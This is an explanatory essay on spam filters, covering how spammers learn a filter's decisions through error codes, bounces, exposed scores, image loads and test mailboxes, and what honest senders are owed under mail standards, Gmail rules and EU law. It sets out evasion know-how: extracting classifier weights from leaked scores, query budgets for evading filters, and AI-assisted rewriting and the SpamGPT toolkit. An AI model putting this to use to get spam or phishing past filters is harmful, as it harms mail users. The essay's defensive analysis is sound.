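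Removal after delivery makes a poisoned rule more harmful because the rule also applies to past mail. A false rule against a company's invoices would normally block only new ones, but with removal it could also take last week's invoices out of the inbox. A provider can limit the damage by quarantining messages instead of deleting them, and restoring them automatically when it withdraws the rule.

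Even a system that learns which responses work could be misled by false bug reports. Meta's system treats bug reports as a sign that a response is bothering honest users. In the Instagram experiment, the half million accounts under the old rules filed reports on only about 1,400 account-days in two weeks. A scraper with 1,400 accounts could have doubled that number by filing one report from each, which might have made an effective response seem to bother too many honest users. Wilson and colleagues describe no such attack, and the system also factors in how active users remain.

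An operator can contain many of these attacks by letting rules expire. In Google's 2020 data, 80% of phishing campaigns lasted less than a week, so a rule that expires after seven days would have outlasted most of them. A false rule would also expire, even if nobody noticed it. Spammers who learned the expiry time could repeat an old campaign once its rule had expired, but by then a filter retrained weekly could have learned from it.

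This works only if the poisoned rule hasn't already influenced the model. If a message blocked by a rule automatically becomes a training example labelled "spam", the model can keep blocking a company's mail long after the rule has expired. Stalwart's automatic learning could have this problem if a false rule causes the server to classify a message as spam with high confidence. The operator can avoid it by leaving such messages out of the training set until the rule has been in use for some time without complaints.

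Stored examples let an administrator repair the model later. In Stalwart, an administrator can list the examples that came from one account, delete the false ones and retrain from the rest. Deleting them without a full retraining probably isn't enough, because the scheduled runs only update the existing model. The 180 days of stored mail provide plenty of clean examples for retraining, but they can also include poisoned ones that nobody has found.

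## How spammers find out what a filter decided

In 2006 Graham-Cumming listed three sources of feedback for spammers: non-delivery reports, errors during delivery, and web beacons. He wrote that cutting them off defeats an active attack "trivially". He did not list a mailbox that the spammer owns, which is the hardest source to cut off.

### Error codes during delivery

Mail servers exchange messages using SMTP, a protocol in which the receiving server replies to each command with a numbered code. If the server rejects a message, the code and a short text usually give the reason, and the sender receives them within seconds.

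Botnets have collected these answers in bulk. In August 2010 Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues (2011), in *The Underground Economy of Spam*, obtained access to 16 servers belonging to Cutwail, a botnet that at its peak in 2009 sent an estimated 46.5% of the world's spam. Every bot reported its delivery results to a central server. The records covered 1.7 trillion attempts since June 2009:

| Result | Share of all attempts |
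|---|---|
| Server accepted the message | 30.3% |
| Address didn't exist | 37% |
| Server refused the bot because of a blocklist | 12% |
| Connection timed out | 8% |
| Server called the content spam | 2% |
| Other errors | 10% |

Stone-Gross and colleagues gave the failures as percentages of all errors, which the table converts to shares of all attempts. (Their wording leaves it unclear whether the figure for content was also a percentage of errors.)

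Only the content errors reveal how a filter classified the wording. Still, 2% of 1.7 trillion is tens of billions of errors, while Lowd and Meek's more efficient attack used 3,083 queries. Most of these errors must have repeated earlier decisions about the same campaigns, so they were of little further use to spammers.

Spammers learn little when a server accepts a message, since it may still go to the spam folder. Stone-Gross and colleagues thought that much less than 30.3% of the spam reached its readers. An operator can therefore hide most of the filter's decisions by accepting spam and filing it without telling the sender, but then has to receive and store all of it.

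Spammers also use error codes for more than testing their wording. *B@bel* (Stringhini, Egele and colleagues, 2012) lists three things that a spammer would want to know: whether the server has blocked the bot's IP address, whether the sender should try again later, and whether the recipient exists. The third is the most valuable, because the spammer can permanently delete a nonexistent address from the list. *Master of Puppets* (2015), a later analysis of Cutwail's source code, repeats the team's finding that spammers routinely cleaned their lists this way.

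### Giving bots false answers

Stringhini and colleagues proposed exploiting this habit. If a server recognises a bot, it can reply that the recipient doesn't exist. Spammers who believe the reply will delete a working address, while those who ignore all such replies will keep sending to nonexistent addresses, which made up more than a third of Cutwail's attempts.

To test the idea, the researchers ran 32 malware samples from four botnets in a closed environment. They redirected the bots' outgoing mail to their own server, which always replied that the recipient didn't exist. The targets included 3,632 addresses in the researchers' spamtrap, a set of addresses without real users. If the spammers believed the false replies, the rest of the botnet would stop sending to those addresses too.

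The experiment ran for 73 days in the summer of 2011 and covered 29 campaigns. Five of the campaigns never sent mail to the 3,632 addresses again. Stringhini and colleagues calculated a confidence above 99% that this was not chance for three of the five, but the other two had sent too little mail to judge.

The three campaigns had sent 19% of the messages that the whole spamtrap received from the 29 campaigns (550,776 of 2,864,474). This share is an estimate, rather than a measurement, of how much spam false replies might have prevented if the server had given them for every address in the trap. Of the 29 campaigns, 24 carried on despite the false replies. Stringhini and colleagues called the results preliminary.

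A spammer may also notice the deception. The researchers expected spammers to become suspicious if a server rejected every address at a domain, and suggested giving false replies only some of the time. But a spammer with a mailbox at the provider can send a message there, and if the server replies that the mailbox doesn't exist, the spammer knows the reply is false.

The method also depends on recognising bots reliably. B@bel identified them by their SMTP "dialect", the small differences in how programs write and order their commands. In 40 days of mail to a university department, it flagged 260,074 of 621,919 deliveries as spam. The researchers found no other evidence that 2,074 of these were spam. Any honest senders of those messages would have received a false notice that a colleague's address no longer existed.

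B@bel couldn't recognise spam sent through ordinary mail servers or hijacked webmail accounts, because these use SMTP in the same way for spammers as for honest customers. False replies were therefore better suited to countering the botnets of 2011 than spammers who send through such servers.

### Bounces and exposed scores

A server that accepts a message but then can't deliver it may send back a non-delivery report, or bounce. The bounce goes to the return address, so a spammer who forges that address learns nothing from it. A spammer who sends from working accounts can collect the bounces, which sometimes contain more than the reason for the failure.

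Proofpoint Email Protection, a filter for organisations, wrote details of its spam scoring into message headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. If someone wrote to an address that didn't exist at a customer's organisation, a mail server behind the filter could return the message with those headers attached, which let outsiders read the scores.

Security researchers collected such scores and trained a copy of the classifier on them. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the official record of the vulnerability, attackers could use what they learned from the copy to write messages that scored better. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, traces the work to a 2019 talk at the DerbyCon security conference.

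If a filter scores messages by adding up 1,000 word weights and a constant, a spammer can in principle calculate them all from the exact scores of 1,001 suitably different messages. If the filter gives only yes-or-no answers, finding a single good disguise could take up to 14,000 queries.

Proofpoint rated the problem low in severity in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020). It wrote that the exposed score was an interim value that the product didn't use directly to block spam, and that it updated its spam rules every five minutes. It added that most customers also used a newer engine, which updated its model in real time and separately for each recipient.

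The separate models are the stronger defence, because a copy of the filter made from one recipient's scores may wrongly predict another's. Updating every five minutes helps only if the updates change the parts of the filter that the copy reproduces, and a new rule may leave most word weights unchanged. Proofpoint published no measurement of how quickly the copy lost accuracy.

Customers could easily close the leak by no longer adding the header, which Proofpoint said had no effect on filtering. The company's main recommendation was to check that a recipient exists before passing the message on, so that the server behind the filter has nothing to bounce. If the filter rejects unknown recipients during delivery, spammers can learn which addresses exist, as Cutwail's bots were already doing with other servers, but this reveals much less about the filter than its scores do.

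### What an image load reveals

Spammers can track individual messages with web beacons, which Graham-Cumming used to find good words. The sender puts a different image address in each copy, and the sender's server records which images mail programs fetch.

For years, mail services countered beacons by not loading images. *Now displaying images in messages from your contacts* (de Kloet, 2009) explained that Gmail usually showed placeholders instead of images because spammers could use images and links to confirm that an address was real. In 2009, Gmail began showing images in messages from the user's contacts.

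In December 2013 Gmail began showing images automatically. Rae-Grant (2013) announced in *Images Now Showing* that Google would serve them through its own proxy servers, which fetch images on the user's behalf. According to Gmail's help page, as quoted in *Google uses proxy to load Gmail images* (2013), senders could no longer learn the user's IP address or location, but they might still be able to tell whether someone had opened a message with a unique image link.

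The proxy also stored a copy of each image. According to Word to the Wise's *Gmail deploys image proxy servers* (2013), it downloaded the image from the sender's server when the user first opened the message. Later openings could use the stored copy, so a sender could no longer count them reliably, but a spammer testing a filter only needs to detect the first opening. Gmail had therefore improved its users' privacy while giving spammers back a way to learn the filter's decisions that placeholders had mostly blocked.

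Apple's *Mail Privacy Protection & Privacy* (2025) describes a different approach, in which its Mail app downloads remote images in the background by default, whether or not the user opens the message. An image load should therefore no longer show that anyone has read the message. The requests also pass through two relays, neither of which has access to both the user's IP address and the message's contents. SendGrid's *Understanding Apple Mail Privacy Protection and Open Events* also tells senders that Apple fetches the tracking image even if the recipient never opens the mail.

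Apple's advance fetching of images may make beacons more informative to a spammer testing a filter. Bird's *Apple Mail Privacy Protection's impact on email* reports that its sending service had not seen Apple fetch images in advance for messages in the spam folder. If Apple does so only for the inbox, the spammer can learn the filter's decision from whether the image loads, without anyone opening the message.

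Suppose that half of a spammer's test messages reach the inbox and that recipients open 5% of those. Without background loading, if a message's images don't load, the chance that it reached the inbox falls only from 50% to 49%. If the mail program instead loads the images of every message in the inbox and none in the spam folder, the spammer learns from each test whether the message reached the inbox.

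Suped's *Will Apple MPP or Gmail machine opens occur on emails delivered to spam?* (2025), updated in October 2026, warns that in practice an automatic image load doesn't prove that a message is in the inbox. The program may have fetched the image before the message moved to the spam folder, or the user may have displayed the image in the spam folder. A single load is therefore unreliable evidence, but a spammer can compare the loads from many copies.

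In *Apple's "Protect Mail Activity" Doesn't Work*, the developer Mike Cardwell disputes that the feature works as described. Even after hours of waiting, two iPhones fetched a message's images only when Cardwell opened it, so the sender still learned when it was opened, though not from which IP address. Cardwell reported this to Apple in early 2025, and Apple replied that the feature worked as expected. Both phones used the same email account, and Cardwell suggested that the type of connection or the country might explain the result.

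Users can stop image loads from revealing the filter's decision by blocking images until they ask for them, an option Apple still offers in Mail's settings. A provider could also fetch the images in every message it accepts, including those it files as spam. Image loads would then reveal nothing about the filter's decision but would confirm to spammers that the provider had accepted the mail.

### Clicks and replies

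The operator receiving the mail has less control over clicks. A link can identify the recipient just as an image can, and if someone follows it, the message has evidently reached a person. A reply or a sale shows the same thing. The operator can't hide these signals without blocking the link or the reply.

Clicks are a slow way to test a filter because hardly anyone responds to spam. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who find a message in the inbox clicks on its link. If a spammer sends 50,000 copies and they all reach the inbox, the spammer can expect five clicks, and the chance of getting none is less than 1%. A spammer who gets none can therefore infer that the filter probably blocked at least some of the copies.

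At that rate, the Lowd and Meek attack that needs fewer queries, 3,083, would take about 154 million messages. Stone-Gross and colleagues found spammers charging $100 to $500 per million messages in 2010, so the attack would cost $15,000 to $77,000. A spammer could also rent a botnet for $10,000 a month and send all the messages within two days. Some of the messages would also lead to sales, which would recover part of the cost. A spammer with a mailbox to check needs only one message per query, so all 3,083 would cost less than $2 at the same prices.

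Spammers can learn the filter's decision more quickly from automatic replies, such as holiday notices. If a mail service sends these only for messages outside the spam folder, each reply shows the spammer that a message passed the filter. The service can prevent this by not sending automatic replies to strangers, though some honest strangers would then wait in vain for an answer.

### Test accounts

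An email provider has to let users see which folder a message is in, so anyone who can open an account can send test messages to it and see where they land.

Honest companies pay for services that check whether their newsletters reach the inbox. Mailgun's *Spam Testing* describes a system that sends a customer's message to "seed" accounts at major providers and reports where it arrived and what the spam filters decided. Saleshandy, which sells a similar service, lists its price as $23 a month and a competitor's as $59.

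Criminals also have tools for checking whether their messages get past a filter. In *SpamGPT* (2025), the security company Varonis describes a toolkit that sellers were advertising on underground forums for $5,000. According to the report, the toolkit sends test messages to the buyer's own mailboxes and automatically checks whether they reach the inbox. If one lands in the spam folder, the buyer can change the text or the sending server before starting the campaign. The toolkit also collects bounces and automatic replies. One screenshot showed 20 sending servers and four test mailboxes.

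Information Age's *SpamGPT turns AI into phishing playbook* (2025) reports that its journalists found another advertisement for the toolkit on the messaging app Telegram. The advertisement had about 11,900 views and promised a "first major release" soon. Neither report measured how much mail the toolkit got past a filter, so the promise of guaranteed inbox delivery is only a sales claim. But the sellers evidently expected spammers to pay for automated testing.

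The provider can make testing harder by limiting how many accounts one person can open and closing accounts that look like test mailboxes. If it closed each such account after 50 test messages, Lowd and Meek's attack that needs fewer test messages would take 62 accounts. The rewriting attacks with language models, which stopped after eight rounds, would need only one account.

#### An answer without a reason

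A test mailbox shows where a message went but not why. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes how not knowing the reason makes Facebook's spam detection harder to study from outside. Four layers check in turn for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, unusual activity and forbidden content, and a blocked attacker usually can't tell which layer blocked them. The first layer also stops attackers who send many queries in a short time.

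If a filter penalises both the text and the sending server, correcting only one of them may leave the message in the spam folder. The spammer may then wrongly conclude that the correction was useless. In Lowd and Meek's attack, by contrast, only the words changed, so any difference in the filter's decisions was due to the words.

Attackers can also replace queries with skill and patience. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which participants altered ten phishing web pages to fool seven detectors. Four teams fooled all seven with every page:

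| Final rank | Queries | Days until the last submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 42 |
| 2 | 343 | – |
| 3 | 608 | 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | – |

The contest rewarded teams for using few queries. The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, had planned to build a copy of the detectors, which takes many queries. When they saw that the leading team had used only a few hundred, they relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. The third-placed team, a single person, used almost twice as many queries but finished 30 days sooner. The winners finished later partly because they waited to see how the others did.

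These detectors returned a probability for each page, so the contestants learned more from a query than a spammer learns from a mailbox. Even so, the contest suggests that limiting queries makes an attack more work but doesn't prevent a skilled attacker from succeeding.

### Filters that spammers can run themselves

Spammers can also test messages without contacting the target. Every Cutwail control server had its own copy of SpamAssassin. After a customer wrote a message template, the server automatically ran it through SpamAssassin, and the customer could adjust it until it passed. An operator who uses SpamAssassin can't detect these tests or withhold the results.

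The bots also regularly looked up their own IP addresses on several public blocklists and reported the results to the control server. About 13% of bots were on at least one list an hour after coming online, 46% after three hours and 75% after six. The botnet's operators could therefore see which bots were still unlisted, and such bots sold for more on a spammers' forum. Public blocklists are hard to hide from spammers because any mail server can consult them.

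Like any substitute filter, the copy lacks the target's own training mail and sender records. Prices on the forum suggest that this mattered. Addresses at free services such as Gmail, Hotmail and Yahoo cost about half as much as others, and Stone-Gross and colleagues thought this was probably because those services had better filters.

Attackers who can't easily test a filter may guess. Apruzzese and colleagues also studied phishing pages that a security company's detector had analysed in July 2022. Outsiders could learn the detector's decision on a page only by subscribing to the company's product and waiting for the page to appear on a blocklist. The detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages, and the researchers went through about 4,600 of them to find 100 that seemed designed to evade it.

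The attackers used simple tricks that took almost no effort. Of the 100 pages, 23 had a blurred logo, 20 had cropped images, and 16 left out the company's name. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the attackers probably hadn't calculated these changes from a model, but couldn't rule it out.

Hiding filter decisions can help most when an organisation runs its own filter and gives mailboxes only to its staff. If it removes scores from headers, sends no bounces or automatic replies to strangers, blocks remote images and files spam silently, an outsider can only guess what the filter decided or infer it from clicks and human replies. An attacker who takes over one employee's mailbox can test messages again, unless the filter makes its decisions separately for each recipient. An open mail service can't keep spammers from having mailboxes, so the same measures mostly make testing slower and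 more expensive.

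## What honest senders are owed, by standard and by law

Hiding a filter's decisions from spammers also hides them from honest senders. Suppose a joiner emails a customer an invoice for €2,400, payable within 30 days, and the customer's filter mistakes it for spam.

If the receiving server rejects the message during delivery, the joiner's mail service gets an error code and sends the joiner a failure notice, usually within minutes. The joiner can then phone the customer or send the invoice another way.

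If the server accepts the message and files it as spam, the joiner's mail program shows an ordinary sent message. The customer can find the invoice in the spam folder but has little reason to look there. The joiner probably won't notice a problem until the payment is overdue, and may then send a similarly worded reminder, which the filter may misfile too.

If the server accepts a message and then silently deletes it, neither the sender nor the recipient can find it. The operator also loses a chance to correct the filter. A customer who finds an invoice in the spam folder can mark it as "not spam", and a sender whose mail bounces can complain. Silent deletion produces no complaint and no label, so the filter can keep making the same mistake after every retraining.

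| Treatment | Joiner | Customer | Spammer without a mailbox at the provider | Spammer with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Learns within minutes | Learns nothing | Learns within seconds | Learns within seconds |
| Spam folder | Learns nothing | Can find the message | Learns nothing directly | Learns by looking |
| Silent dropping | Learns nothing | Learns nothing | Learns nothing directly | Learns from the message's absence |

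Silently dropping a message therefore hides no more from spammers than putting it in the spam folder does. The advantages of dropping it are that the operator needn't store the spam and that recipients can't open a dangerous message out of curiosity.

Such losses needn't be rare. The better Waterloo filter in the 2007 tests blocked about 0.3% of legitimate mail even when it received labels promptly. At that rate, a firm that sends 400 invoices a month would lose about one a month. The theoretical price of opacity counts a lost invoice as one classification error, whatever the invoice is worth.

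### What the mail standard permits

*RFC 5321 SMTP* (Klensin, 2008) sets out the rules that mail servers are supposed to follow. A server may refuse mail for any operational or technical reason that makes sense to its operator, and it should then reply with the code 550. But a server that answers "250 OK" takes responsibility for the message. If it then can't deliver the message, it must notify the return address.

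Under one exception in the standard, a server should not send a bounce about hostile content unless the operator is confident that it will reach someone who can use it. Spammers often forge return addresses, so many of these bounces would go to strangers.

The other exception is silent dropping, which the standard permits in practice but describes as "extremely dangerous". Operators should consider it only when they have very high confidence that a message is seriously fraudulent or otherwise inappropriate. A filter's score is a poor measure of that confidence. Naive Bayes, for example, treats related words as independent evidence, so it can assign a probability close to 1 to the wrong classification.

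These rules don't help the joiner if the invoice lands in the spam folder. They require a notice when delivery fails, and a message in any folder of the recipient's mailbox counts as delivered.

Ned Freed, who wrote several email standards, thought the official warnings against silently dropping mail were unrealistic (*Re: per user post-data rejects*, a 2010 mailing-list thread). He still preferred rejection because of false positives, provided that it didn't cause new problems. Once the server has received the whole message, rejecting it takes no more bandwidth than dropping it.

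The receiving server has to decide quickly whether to reject a message. The standard requires it to keep the wait after the end of a message as short as possible, because a sending server that gives up waiting will send the message again. Kaspersky's quarantine and Microsoft's removal of delivered mail both act too late for the server to reject the message, so it can only send a bounce or not notify the sender. An operator who retrains slowly and relies on these methods to catch new campaigns will therefore make more decisions that honest senders never hear about.

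The standard also restricts false answers. When a sender uses the VRFY command to ask whether an address exists, a server can refuse to confirm it, but it must then give a neutral reply and may not claim that every address is invalid. Stringhini and colleagues gave bots false replies at a different step of delivery, so this rule doesn't directly cover those replies, but they conflict with its purpose.

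The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the main internet standards, has approved a successor to the standard. The new version, IETF's *SMTP* (2025), keeps the warning about silently dropping mail but slightly widens the grounds for doing so, adding messages that "pose a significant risk". Klensin and Murchison (2026), in *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols*, recommend that receiving servers return detailed, machine-readable error codes, which help senders find the exact reason for a failure. IETF's *Revision of core Email specifications* lists the new standard as waiting for a document it refers to. In early November 2026 the applicability statement was waiting for input from its authors.

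### What Gmail tells bulk senders

Google's rules for bulk senders show how much a large provider is willing to disclose. Anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours, even once, permanently counts as a bulk sender. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, bulk senders must prove which domain their mail comes from, encrypt the connection, make it easy to unsubscribe and keep spam reports low.

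Google introduced the rules in February 2024 and began enforcing them more strictly in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections. Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) dates the warning to 3 November and notes that the requirements hadn't changed.

The detailed error codes in the FAQ concern the sender's technical set-up. Separate codes report, for example, that a message failed SPF (a check that the sending server may send for the domain), that it failed DKIM (a check of a digital signature), or that it arrived over an unencrypted connection. Google discloses less about other problems:

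| Problem | What Google may do | What the sender can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication, server address or encryption | Reject the message or file it as spam | The exact fault, if Google rejects the message |
| Spam reports above 0.3% | Deliver less to the inbox and refuse help with delivery problems | A daily rate |
| No one-click unsubscribe in marketing mail | Refuse help with delivery problems | That the sender doesn't meet the rule |
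| Mail that looks like spam | Reject it or file it as spam | At most a general reason |

The general reasons still reveal something about content. Netcore Cloud's *Gmail Spam SMTP error codes and their solutions* quotes a rejection in which Gmail calls a message "likely unsolicited mail" without naming the words or features responsible. Spam Resource's *Gmail* (2023) reproduces a more specific notice, in which Gmail reports an unusual rate of unsolicited mail containing one of the sender's web domains, so a spammer who gets it knows to replace the link.

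Authentication errors are much safer to disclose than errors about wording, which give a spammer a way to remove evidence. A spammer who corrects a missing signature ties the campaign more firmly to a domain, which gives the filter better evidence about the sender.

Stricter enforcement can help honest senders, because a rejection reveals a problem that delivery to the spam folder would have hidden. But Google reserves the right to send messages with the same technical faults to spam instead, so a sender who sees no errors can't be sure that nothing is wrong.

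The daily spam rate can also mislead senders. Google wants them to keep it below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. For 5,000 messages, that means fewer than five reports, and never fifteen or more. But recipients have little reason to report messages that are already in the spam folder, so if Gmail wrongly files most of a newsletter there, its sender may see a low rate.

The joiner sends far too little mail to count as a bulk sender, and the rules don't cover mail to Google Workspace business accounts. Rejections from those accounts can include the tag "gcdp". Google's *Gmail SMTP errors and codes* explains that this tag marks an error caused by a rule the customer's own administrator created, so the joiner knows to ask the customer rather than Google.

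### Whether European law requires a reason

In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users a clear and specific reason when they restrict content as illegal or against their terms. The duty covers removal, blocking and reduced visibility. According to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the duty applies only if the service knows the user's electronic contact details, and the reason is due by the date the restriction begins.

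This probably does not cover a misfiled email. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) recognise that web-based email may qualify as hosting, but they also list interpersonal communication services as examples of "mere conduits", which only transmit information and do not have to give reasons under Article 17. A mailbox stores messages, so a court could treat that part of the service as hosting. Even then, the joiner would have to show that an outside sender counts as a user of the customer's mailbox service.

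The recitals are clearer that ordinary email isn't an online platform, because the sender chooses a limited number of recipients. So the Act's additional duties for platforms don't apply to ordinary email. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, explains that the European Commission's special powers cover only the largest platforms and search engines, so national authorities would have to enforce any duty on email providers.

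Article 17 also has an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which seems intended for spam. Applying it to a filter would be awkward, because the exception depends on what the message is, and the operator knows only what the filter predicts. The joiner's invoice is neither deceptive nor high-volume, so the exception wouldn't cover it. An operator who stayed silent about everything the filter classified as bulk spam would break the rule whenever the filter was wrong, without knowing which messages were affected.

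The exception would also not cover some real abuse. Senders of "boutique" phishing could argue that a few dozen messages weren't high-volume, so they were owed a reason.

#### An undisclosed restriction on X

Dutch courts have examined a similar false positive on the social network X. In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a paying user, posted a link to a news report about criticism of an EU proposal to scan private messages for child abuse material. X's automated system flagged the post as possible abuse material and restricted the whole account. Mekić's posts stopped appearing in searches and in the timelines of people who didn't follow the account. Mekić learned of the restriction from other users.

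X's first reply was a standard message that didn't mention any restriction. X said it sent an explanation in November, but couldn't show that Mekić had received it. In January 2024, three months after the restriction, X's lawyer identified the post responsible and confirmed that the post had broken no rule.

In July 2024 the Court of Amsterdam (2024) found that X had breached Article 17. The judge rejected X's argument that its size made individual explanations disproportionate, because X had offered no evidence for this and the Act requires more of large platforms. The judge also ordered X to provide a proper contact point or pay a penalty of €100 a day.

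X had to refund only $1.87, or about six days of the subscription. The court based the refund on breach of contract, not on the Act, although Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, called it the first award of damages under the Act. The judge found a violation of Article 17 in the reasoning but refused to declare one formally, because Mekić by then knew why X had imposed the restriction. Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, wrote incorrectly that the court had declared a violation. A right to reasons may therefore be worth little to someone who first has to discover the restriction and go to court.

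#### Access to a spam filter's labels

Mekić also asked X for personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. X released internal moderation notes but blacked out large parts, arguing that these would reveal trade secrets about its moderation, spam filters and advertising. On 14 April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely against X. MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026) reports a penalty of €4,000 for each day X fails to comply.

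ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports that the judges read the unredacted notes and considered each kind of information separately. They ordered X to disclose the spam filter's labels, because there were only a few, some were out of date, and X hadn't shown that disclosing them would put the system at any concrete risk. X could withhold employees' names. It could also give only the day of each automated action, since the exact times might show bot operators how fast its systems respond.

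Three days later, the Dutch members of parliament Kathmann and Dassen (2026) asked the government, in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, what the ruling meant for the right of access. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the Amsterdam District Court upheld penalty payments against X in a separate decision.

The GDPR may be more useful to the joiner than Article 17, because it applies whether or not email counts as hosting. A spam label that a provider has stored against an identifiable person's address is probably personal data. But the joiner would have to suspect the filter before asking the provider, and the answer could take a month.

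### Telling honest senders without helping spammers

Bursztein advised keeping feedback minimal, and X defended its redactions, on the same grounds, that abusers will use whatever a service discloses to adjust their behaviour. Freed and the Amsterdam judges were more concerned about people who had been wrongly blocked and couldn't correct a mistake they didn't know about.

The joiner and the spammer both want to know whether a message was accepted, and a rejection that omits the reason still informs both. Omitting the reason does prevent more serious leaks, such as Proofpoint's exposed scores. Giving no response at all protects an open provider less than a company with mailboxes only for staff, because spammers can open test accounts at the open provider. But each test account takes money or effort, and a rejection would give spammers the same information without one.

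The joiner needs an answer about one message, whereas a spammer usually needs many. Several compromises try to use this difference.

#### Notices for authenticated senders

Klensin's standard already allows servers to answer VRFY requests only from authenticated users. A similar rule for blocked mail would let servers limit bounces to messages that pass SPF or DKIM for the same domain as their return address. Those bounces are much less likely to go to a stranger whose address was forged.

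Authentication doesn't show that a sender is honest, because a spammer can register a domain and set it up correctly. Google helps a bulk sender with delivery problems only if the sender meets all of Google's requirements, not just authentication, and a sender whose spam rate has exceeded 0.3% must first stay below that for seven consecutive days. A similar condition for notices would make spammers spend time building a good record, but it would also exclude new businesses.

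The provider could also limit notices to, for example, five a day for each domain, which the joiner would rarely reach. Of Lowd and Meek's two attacks, the one that needs fewer queries uses 3,083, so it would take 617 days with one domain or about six days with 100. However, the eight-round rewriting attacks would need only two days and one domain.

#### Totals

A provider could instead tell each sender how many of the day's messages reached the inbox, but a spammer can work out individual filter decisions from an exact total. Suppose the spammer sends four versions of a message, in one, two, four and eight copies, and the provider reports that 11 of the 15 copies arrived. If the filter treats all copies of a version alike, only 8 + 2 + 1 gives 11, so it blocked the version with four copies and delivered the others.

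With 4,095 messages, the spammer could test 12 versions a day in this way. The 3,083 queries would take 257 days with one domain and under three days with 100. If the provider rounded the share delivered to the nearest 10%, each report could show only 11 values, enough for three yes-or-no answers. The attack would then take about ten days with 100 domains.

Rounded totals would still show a newsletter publisher that a third of the copies of an issue had not reached subscribers. They wouldn't help the joiner, because the provider would have to withhold totals from small senders to keep single decisions hidden. If the joiner sends a provider one message a day, a daily total would reveal the decision on that message.

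#### Delayed notices

If the provider waits a week to tell the joiner that it blocked the invoice, the joiner still has 23 days to resend it before payment is due. The same delay would make a notice useless for a bid with a deadline or a password reset. A spammer would get the notice too late to adjust a 13-hour campaign, but could use it in the next one if the filter hadn't changed much.

Where Article 17 applies, such a delay would be unlawful, because the reason is due by the date the restriction begins. The Court of Appeal's solution of giving the day but not the time hides how fast the system reacted without necessarily making the person wait.

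#### Telling the recipient

A provider can also send recipients a daily list of the messages it has blocked, with the sender and subject of each. The list tells spammers nothing new, because they would need a mailbox with the provider to see it, and could then already check which of their messages arrived. If a company gives mailboxes only to its staff, the list reveals less to spammers than any notice to senders would. It would also work for mail that the server would otherwise drop silently. However, a joiner whose invoice is blocked still depends on the customer to read the list and recognise the invoice among the spam.
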